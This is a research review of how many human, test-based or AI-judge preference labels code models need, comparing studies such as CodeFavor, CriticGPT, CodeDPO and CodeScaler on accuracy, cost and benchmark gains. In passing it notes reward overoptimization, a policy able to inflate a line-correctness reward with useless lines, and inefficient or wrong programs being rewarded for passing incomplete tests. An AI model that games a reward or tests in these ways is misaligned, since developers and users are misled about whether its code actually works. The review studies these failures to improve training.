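*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeFavor, a project on predicting which of two programs is better. For the project, 18 software developers, nearly all with more than two years' experience, compared pairs of short Python programs. They had no time limit but took less than ten minutes per pair on average. Three developers labelled each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with an independent answer. They determined that answer by running tests for correctness, counting processor instructions for efficiency, and scanning for known weaknesses for security.

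The developers' scores were 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for efficiency and 59.7% for security. Each tie counted as half a correct answer, and the reported number of ties makes it possible to separate missed differences from wrong choices:

| Property | Right choice | Tie | Wrong choice | Average time per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 6.8 minutes |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | About 9 minutes |
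| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | About 9 minutes |

When the developers preferred one program in a pair, they chose the working one over the broken one about 93% of the time, which corresponds to a factor of only 1.4 in the label-noise formula. Their accuracy may be lower on training data, because every pair they judged combined a person's correct solution with a model's failed one, and the difference in style may have helped them tell the two apart. A policy in training produces pairs in which both programs have the same style, and often the same bug.

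Developers can share the same weakness in judging code, and security is a clear example. In almost three-quarters of the pairs, the developers saw no difference between a program with a known weakness and a repaired version. A tie doesn't show which program is better, so 2,000 security pairs would yield only about 520 usable comparisons. Hiring more developers with the same background would not help much, since they would lack the same specialist knowledge.

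The developers' confidence ratings would not have revealed the problem. None reported low confidence on any of the three properties, and they reported very high confidence more often on security (19.2%) than on efficiency (11.3%), even though they scored 15 points higher on efficiency. Keeping only the confident labels could therefore keep many of the errors.

Each person took an average of 7.8 minutes per comparison across all three properties. The totals below apply this rate to 2,000 comparisons, the threshold in Gao and colleagues' simulation, and to 20,000, roughly the number of chosen labels in Google DeepMind's experiment. The pay figures assume $51 an hour, since Chen and colleagues' annotators earned $23 for 27 minutes' work.

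| Comparisons | Developers per comparison | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 260 | $13,000 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 780 | $40,000 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 2,600 | $133,000 |
| 20,000 | 3 | 7,800 | $398,000 |

One person working 40 hours a week would need six and a half weeks for the smallest job and almost four years for the largest. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues estimate a lower cost of $6.10 for three labels on one pair, but they assume California's minimum wage, which is unlikely to attract experienced programmers.

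Even this many hours is probably too few for more realistic programs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a review of one answer containing code. At that pace, 20,000 judgments would take about 16,700 hours. Writing a review is more work than choosing between two programs, but a careful choice requires much of the same reading and testing.

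### Marking individual lines

*Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation* (Wong and Tan, 2025) describes cRLHF, a method that aims to get more out of a small group of annotators by asking for more detail and giving reliable annotators more weight. Several annotators mark each line of a program as correct or wrong. The method estimates each annotator's reliability from 19 questions with known answers, then combines the marks using Bayes' theorem.

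If annotator i is right with probability qᵢ, the method gives them the weight ln(qᵢ/(1 − qᵢ)). It adds the weight if the annotator marks the line as correct and subtracts it otherwise. If the total is S, the probability that the line is correct is 1/(1 + exp(−S)).

Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time approve a line, and one who is right 80% of the time rejects it. The weights are 0.41, 0.41 and −1.39, which add up to −0.58. The line then has a 36% probability of being correct, so the more reliable annotator outweighs the other two, whereas a simple majority vote would have approved the line.

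The formula assumes that annotators err independently, so it handles random mistakes well but shared ones badly. If ten annotators with 60% reliability all approve a line, it gives a 98% probability that the line is correct, even if they all overlooked the same bug.

For each of 17 open code models, Wong and Tan had ten students mark programs for 15 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. The paper gives both four and ten as the number of programs per problem, so each model received feedback on 60 to 150 programs. They used the share of lines judged correct as the reward for PPO, without a reward model.

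Automatic tests then measured correctness. On HumanEval, pass@1 rose for eight models, fell for three and stayed the same for six. If the training had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The average gain was 0.2 percentage points, or about a third of one problem out of 164. A single model contributed more than half of the total. The average gain on MBPP was also 0.2 points.

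With so little feedback, these results neither support nor rule out the method. The experiment also had no comparison with a single annotator or with ordinary RLHF, so it can't show whether combining several people's marks helped. The reward itself may be part of the problem. Even with perfect annotators, a 20-line program with one fatal error can score 95% although it fails its tests, and a policy can raise this score by adding correct but useless lines.

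### Reviewing code with a model's help

A model that points out possible bugs could help with both random and shared mistakes, because it can draw attention to problems that any number of reviewers would miss. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's criticisms. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write reviews.

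Contractors created training examples with known answers by inserting subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describing each bug. They then rated several reviews of each altered program, and the researchers used those ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. The contractors came from the group that labelled data for ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python.

CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone. On programs with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its reviews to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

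CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its reviews often deleted its comments but seldom added their own. The edited reviews covered more of the real problems than reviews people wrote without help, and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with this help outperformed those without it 60% of the time, and the company was beginning to build similar models into its labelling process.

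Another test suggests how many errors ordinary labelling misses. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first labeller had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without CriticGPT, a second person gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates how much the criticism helps reviewers, because CriticGPT had first selected the suspicious answers. But developers who can get second opinions on only some answers could use that selection to choose which ones.

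McAleese and colleagues did not train a code model on the improved labels. They assume that catching more bugs leads to a better policy, and say that testing this directly would be too expensive. The test would require collecting labels with and without help, training a policy on each set, and comparing the programs the policies write. A later experiment for Skywork-Reward-V2 used better-equipped labellers and improved a reward model, but it didn't train a policy either. McAleese and colleagues also warn that a critic can introduce consistent mistakes. If every labeller uses the same critic, its missed or invented bugs can lead to the same errors being repeated across the whole dataset.

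How many fewer labels a developer needs depends on which mistakes the help prevents. Reducing random errors from 16% to 10% would lower the factor from 2.2 to 1.6, so a developer would need 28% fewer labels. Help that exposes a bug most reviewers overlook is more useful, because no number of unaided labels of the same kind would correct that mistake.

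## Preference pairs labelled by tests and by AI judges

A computer can run unit tests on thousands of programs for a few dollars, so developers can collect far more preference pairs from tests than from programmers. They can also have another language model choose the better program. Experiments with both methods show how much a model improves with a given number of pairs when nobody reads the programs. Most of these experiments used tests to label the pairs and a benchmark's own tests to measure correctness, and the main exceptions are those with AI judges.

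### Pairs compared with correct programs alone

In 2021, Askell and colleagues tested whether pairs of correct and incorrect programs teach a model more than the correct programs do alone. They collected about 500,000 Python functions from GitHub projects, choosing ones whose tests ran at least half of the function's lines. They kept each function's definition and description, deleted the rest, and had models of up to 13 billion parameters write new versions. They used the projects' tests to sort these versions into correct and incorrect. They then trained one copy of each model to imitate the correct versions and another as a reward model on the pairs.

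The researchers then generated 100 versions of each function in a separate test set, ranked them with both models, and checked whether the top-ranked version worked. The reward model was hardly better than the imitation model. In some cases, giving it more versions to choose from made its top choice less likely to be correct, a sign of overoptimization. The experiment measured how well models rank programs and did not train a new policy.

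Askell and colleagues' explanation is that correctness has only two levels, so every correct program is an equally good example to imitate. Summaries vary in quality, so a developer who relies on imitation must either discard all but the best or teach the model to copy mediocre ones. The reward model did far better than imitation on comparisons of summaries. The code models had also already been trained on a lot of Python, which made imitation hard to beat.

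Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for trained policies in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*. They gathered solutions to 4,500 APPS problems from people and from three open models with 32 to 34 billion parameters. They ranked the solutions by test results and paired the best with the worst, which gave 3,868 pairs. The table shows pass@5, the share of 500 other APPS problems on which at least one of five attempts passed all the tests. "Imitation" means ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred programs.

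| Model | Before | Imitation | DPO | Imitation, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.6% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 9.4% | 14.8% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 17.8% | 22.0% | 18.6% | 22.0% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 16.0% | 22.0% | 18.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
| Average gain | | 4.6 points | 1.6 points | 3.6 points |

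A gain of about 4 points on 500 shared problems would be statistically significant even if a fifth of the outcomes changed. Five of the six gains from imitation are larger than that, but only one of the six from DPO is. Adding DPO after imitation never helped.

DPO can fail in this way because it trains on the ratio between two programs' probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct program a probability of 30%, the incorrect one 20%, and a third program, outside the pair, 50%. If training changes these to 20%, 0% and 80%, DPO's penalty falls to zero because the model no longer produces the incorrect program. But the correct program is also less likely than before, and if the third one is broken, the model fails more often. Yin and colleagues tracked these probabilities during DPO training and found that the preferred and rejected programs both became less likely.

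For security, they made 3,145 pairs by inserting known weaknesses into working programs, which guaranteed correct labels even for weaknesses that most programmers would miss. On a security benchmark, imitation raised the share of secure programs by 13 to 17 points, to between 84% and 90%, while DPO alone added 0.6 to 3.5 points. The gains from imitation are at least about four standard errors, even if the five attempts at each prompt are counted as one.

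DPO was more useful for qualities without a clear best answer. In all six models, applying it after imitation added 1 to 10 percentage points to the share of working programs that were shorter than a reference solution. This fits Askell and colleagues' distinction between correctness and qualities that vary by degree.

### From 28,500 to 114,000 pairs

*CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains the most informative experiment on the number of pairs. A model wrote programming tasks based on open-source code, then generated 15 programs and a set of tests for each task. This produced about 93,000 pairs for correctness and 21,000 for speed, for about $80 in total. At the pace and pay assumed earlier for experienced developers, one human label per pair would cost about $760,000.

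The researchers trained the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the preference pairs. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add stricter tests to the problems in HumanEval and MBPP.

| Pairs (approximate) | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5% | 28.7% | 57.4% | 48.7% |
| 28,500 | 32.9% | 29.9% | 55.1% | 47.9% |
| 57,000 | 36.6% | 31.7% | 58.1% | 49.9% |
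| 85,500 | 41.5% | 37.8% | 60.7% | 52.6% |
| 114,000 | 42.1% | 38.0% | 61.4% | 53.4% |

The first 28,500 pairs brought no detectable improvement. The model solved about two more HumanEval problems and did slightly worse on MBPP. After the next 57,000 pairs, it solved another 14 HumanEval problems, or 8.5 points, which is probably a real gain. After the last 28,500, it solved one more. Each row comes from a single training run, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

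Under the square-root-log law from the simulated experiments, 28,500 pairs should give about 94% of the gain from 114,000, but here they gave 13% of it on HumanEval. The law describes gold reward under ideal optimization, which may behave differently from correctness after DPO. The amount of training may also have mattered, because if every run made the ten passes over its data that Zhang and colleagues describe, the smallest dataset led to the fewest updates.

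Training on all the pairs raised HumanEval scores by 7 to 13 points in each of eight models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. Half of these models had already received instruction training. The gains are too large and consistent to be chance, but they carried over poorly to DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems, where seven of the eight models gained less than 2 points.

Imitation again accounts for much of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on the preferred programs alone, which gave 70–79% of the full HumanEval gain. Training on the pairs added another 2 to 4 points, or three to six problems. A single difference of that size is not convincing, but all three models improved on all four benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues' version of DPO includes an imitation term, which may explain why it did better than Yin and colleagues' plain DPO.

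The quality of the labels mattered as well as their number. The model had written the tests itself, so some were wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave every program and test a score of 1, then repeatedly updated the scores. A program gains from each test it passes, in proportion to the test's score, and a test gains from each program that passes it:

new score = (1 − d) × old score + d × (sum of the linked scores)

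where d sets how quickly the scores change. In their example, program A passes tests 1 and 2, B passes only test 1, and C passes only test 3. With d at 0.5, the scores after two rounds are 2.69, 1.75 and 1.00. B and C each pass one test, but B scores higher because another program passes the same test.

The final scores decided which programs formed a pair. With these pairs, the 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 42.1% on HumanEval. It reached 37.2% when programs were ranked by the number of tests they passed, and 34.8% when a program had to pass every test to count as correct. With randomly chosen pairs, it fell to 21.3%, ten points below its starting score. A weakness of the scoring method is that when most programs and the tests contain the same mistake, they raise each other's scores.

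### Labels for single functions

Researchers can get more feedback from each program by labelling its parts. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a model split known solutions into functions and write tests for each one. The model being trained then wrote its own versions of these functions. The researchers labelled each version by inserting it into the known solution and running that function's tests.

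The labels were good at locating faults. Replacing the functions labelled incorrect with the reference versions made 74.9% of failing programs pass. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions fixed 32.9%.

They trained models with 1.5, 3 and 6.7 billion parameters that had already learned to follow instructions. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on the hardest benchmarks. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) used 11,440 programs labelled correct or incorrect, while DPO used at most one preference pair for each of 5,018 problems.

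| Training | Runs | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| DPO | 1 | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| KTO, whole-program labels | 3 | 11.3% ± 0.4 | 10.9% ± 0.6 |
| KTO, function labels added | 3 | 12.8% ± 0.0 | 12.3% ± 0.6 |

Function labels scored higher than whole-program labels in all three runs on both benchmarks, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of tasks still could, because every run was tested on the same ones. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 tasks, so the average lead of 1.5 points there is about two tasks. On the other five benchmarks, the two methods differed by at most 0.2 points. DPO's single-run gains over the original model, two tasks on BigCodeBench Hard and 1.2 points on LiveCodeBench, are also too small to distinguish from chance.

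### AI judges

Nechnech and colleagues also replaced the test results with judgments from GPT-5.4 mini, which read each function and its tests and predicted whether it would pass. It recognized 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the working ones. The model trained on its labels scored 9.5% on BigCodeBench Hard, below the original model's score, and 11.2% on LiveCodeBench. Because the judge erred mostly by rejecting working functions, collecting more of its labels would probably not have helped. A stronger judge might help, since reasoning models can be much better at recognizing working programs.

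AI judges are more often used for qualities that tests can't measure. In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) collected four answers to each of 10,000 coding instructions from a pool of 14 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated them on one of five qualities: instruction following, explanation, efficiency, readability or style. For 9,500 instructions, the researchers paired the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. They trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct on these pairs, and separately trained it to imitate about 96,000 GPT-4 answers. Two judges scored the results out of 10, using the same reference answers.

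| Training | Score from GPT-3.5 Turbo | Score from GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.46 | 4.72 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's answers | 5.83 | 5.84 |
| DPO on 9,500 pairs | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| Both | 7.08 | 5.85 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had labelled the pairs, while nearly all of the improvement in GPT-4 Turbo's scores came from imitating GPT-4's answers. Each judge's scores rose most after training that used its own judgments or answers from its own model family. These scores measure simulated approval, and the choice of judge largely determines which training looks better.

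Weyssow and colleagues also report that the tuned model's pass@k improved on HumanEval and HumanEval+, which is evidence about correctness. But the model they recommend was trained on ten times as many GPT-4 answers as preference pairs, so the improvement can't be credited to the 9,500 pairs alone.

### Reinforcement learning on test results

Developers can also use test results as a verifiable reward, without forming pairs. The policy writes several programs for a problem, and each one earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. GRPO then adjusts these rewards for the group's average and spread, as in Hou and colleagues' experiments.

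If one of eight programs passes, it gets an adjusted reward of 2.65, and the seven failures get −0.38 each. If four pass, the rewards are 1 and −1. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every adjusted reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Because all passing programs in a group of eight get the same reward, training can't magnify meaningless differences between them, as it can when a reward model scores them.

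Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems with verified tests. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 25.0% to 37.0%. At the settings they report, training ran for 250 steps with 128 problems per step and eight programs per problem, for a total of 256,000 verdicts. Wen and colleagues' students took about nine minutes to judge a program, so they would have needed more than 38,000 hours to judge that many.

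The researchers then turned some of these verdicts into pairs. They matched programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs, and used them to fine-tune a reward model from Skywork-Reward-V2. They added mismatched examples, in which a program answered a different problem, to teach the reward model to check that a program fits its task. New policies, starting from the same Qwen3 model, then trained on different rewards:

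| Reward during training | Average score on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.0% |
| Original Skywork reward model | 29.3% |
| The same, with zero reward for invalid code | 32.0% |
| The same, after the 52,574 pairs | 38.6% |
| Test results | 37.0% |

The pairs account for about 6.6 points. On the 467 CodeForces problems, the score rose from 10.0% to 19.6%, a gain of more than four standard errors. The 1.6-point lead over training on test results is less certain because each result comes from one run, but the new reward model was ahead on average in all six combinations of two policy sizes and three training sets. The 52,574 pairs are only part of this reward model's training data, since it had already learned from Skywork's 26 million pairs.

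Zhu, Zhou and colleagues tried a looser rule that counted a program as correct if it passed more than 70% of its tests. They conclude that this made the labels worse, but their evidence is weak. The average score fell only from 38.6% to 37.9%, and scores rose on two of the four benchmarks. When the reward model chose the best of eight programs, the looser rule lowered all four scores, each by less than a point.

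### What remains for people

When a model is trained on test results, people specify what each program should do and write tests that wrong programs will fail, instead of judging the programs themselves. Most good tests come from programming contests. DeepCoder kept a problem only if it had at least five tests and an official solution that passed them all. Specifying problems and writing tests is expensive, but developers can reuse a problem's tests on every program the model writes for it.

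Automatically written problems and tests are a partial substitute. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 33.5% and 35.4% after training on two such collections, compared with 37.0% on DeepCoder. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues also used their reward model to train on 20,000 new problems without tests. Adding these to DeepCoder raised the average score from 38.6% to 39.6%, a small gain that could be due to chance.

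People are also still needed to judge readability, design and whether a program does what the user meant. These judgments can matter a lot, since METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass their tests. AI judges may be able to make some of them. Weyssow and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's scores with those of two of the researchers, using a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-3.5's agreement with the two researchers was 0.83 and 0.91 for readability but only 0.29 and 0.32 for instruction following, on which the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.57.

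That comparison covered only 20 answers for each quality, counted scores within two points as agreement, and used a judge that is now several generations old. Still, the judge was weakest at recognizing whether an answer did what the user had asked.

### Incomplete tests

The main objection to test-based labels is that a broken program can pass. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues describe an automatically written problem about arranging flowers, in which n can be any number from 3 to 30, but the tests cover only 3 to 9. A program that tries the possibilities one by one passes every test, since it needs only about 33,000 steps when n is 9. When n is 30, it needs about 10¹⁷ steps, which would take more than 4,000 years at a million steps a second. Training on these tests would reward that program as fully correct.

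The tests supplied with human-written problems can also miss errors. Nechnech and colleagues found a task-scheduling program that passed all the tests for an APPS problem, although one of its functions gave answers that were too low for some inputs. Their own function tests also missed some errors, rejecting 92.6% of deliberately damaged functions.

Measured gains can shrink under stricter tests. After training on Zhang and colleagues' pairs, their best model solved 137 of HumanEval's 164 problems, but 12 of those solutions failed the extra tests in HumanEval+. Another model, StarCoder2 7B, gained 12.8 points on HumanEval but only 4.3 on HumanEval+, so much of its apparent improvement came from programs that were still wrong.

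However, most of the improvement remains on HumanEval+, where the mean gain across Zhang and colleagues' eight models was 8.1 points, compared with 10.0 on HumanEval. Incomplete tests are also easier to correct than a mistake that most reviewers share, because once a developer adds the missing test, a computer can relabel every existing program at almost no cost. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports this, since a model that learned little from two simple tests per problem did improve with the full set. But adding tests corrects only the faults that someone thinks to test for, and it doesn't help with poor design.

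### Why people would need more comparisons

The numbers of test-labelled pairs are at best a lower bound on how many comparisons programmers would have to make for the same gain, partly because programmers make more mistakes than tests do. At the rates of ties and wrong choices in the CodeFavor study, they would need nearly 90,000 comparisons to match CodeScaler's 52,574 pairs.

That estimate assumes that every pair contains one working and one broken program, which a computer can ensure by testing all the programs before pairing them. If programs from a model that succeeds half the time were paired at random, only half the pairs would contain one of each, so programmers would need to make about 175,000 comparisons. At the CodeFavor developers' pace, this would take about 20,000 hours.

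The bound applies only to ordinary comparisons used in the same way, not to written comments like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The experiments didn't look for the smallest number that works, and Yin and colleagues got clear gains by imitating 3,868 good programs. The counts provide no bound for readability or design, because the tests didn't measure either.
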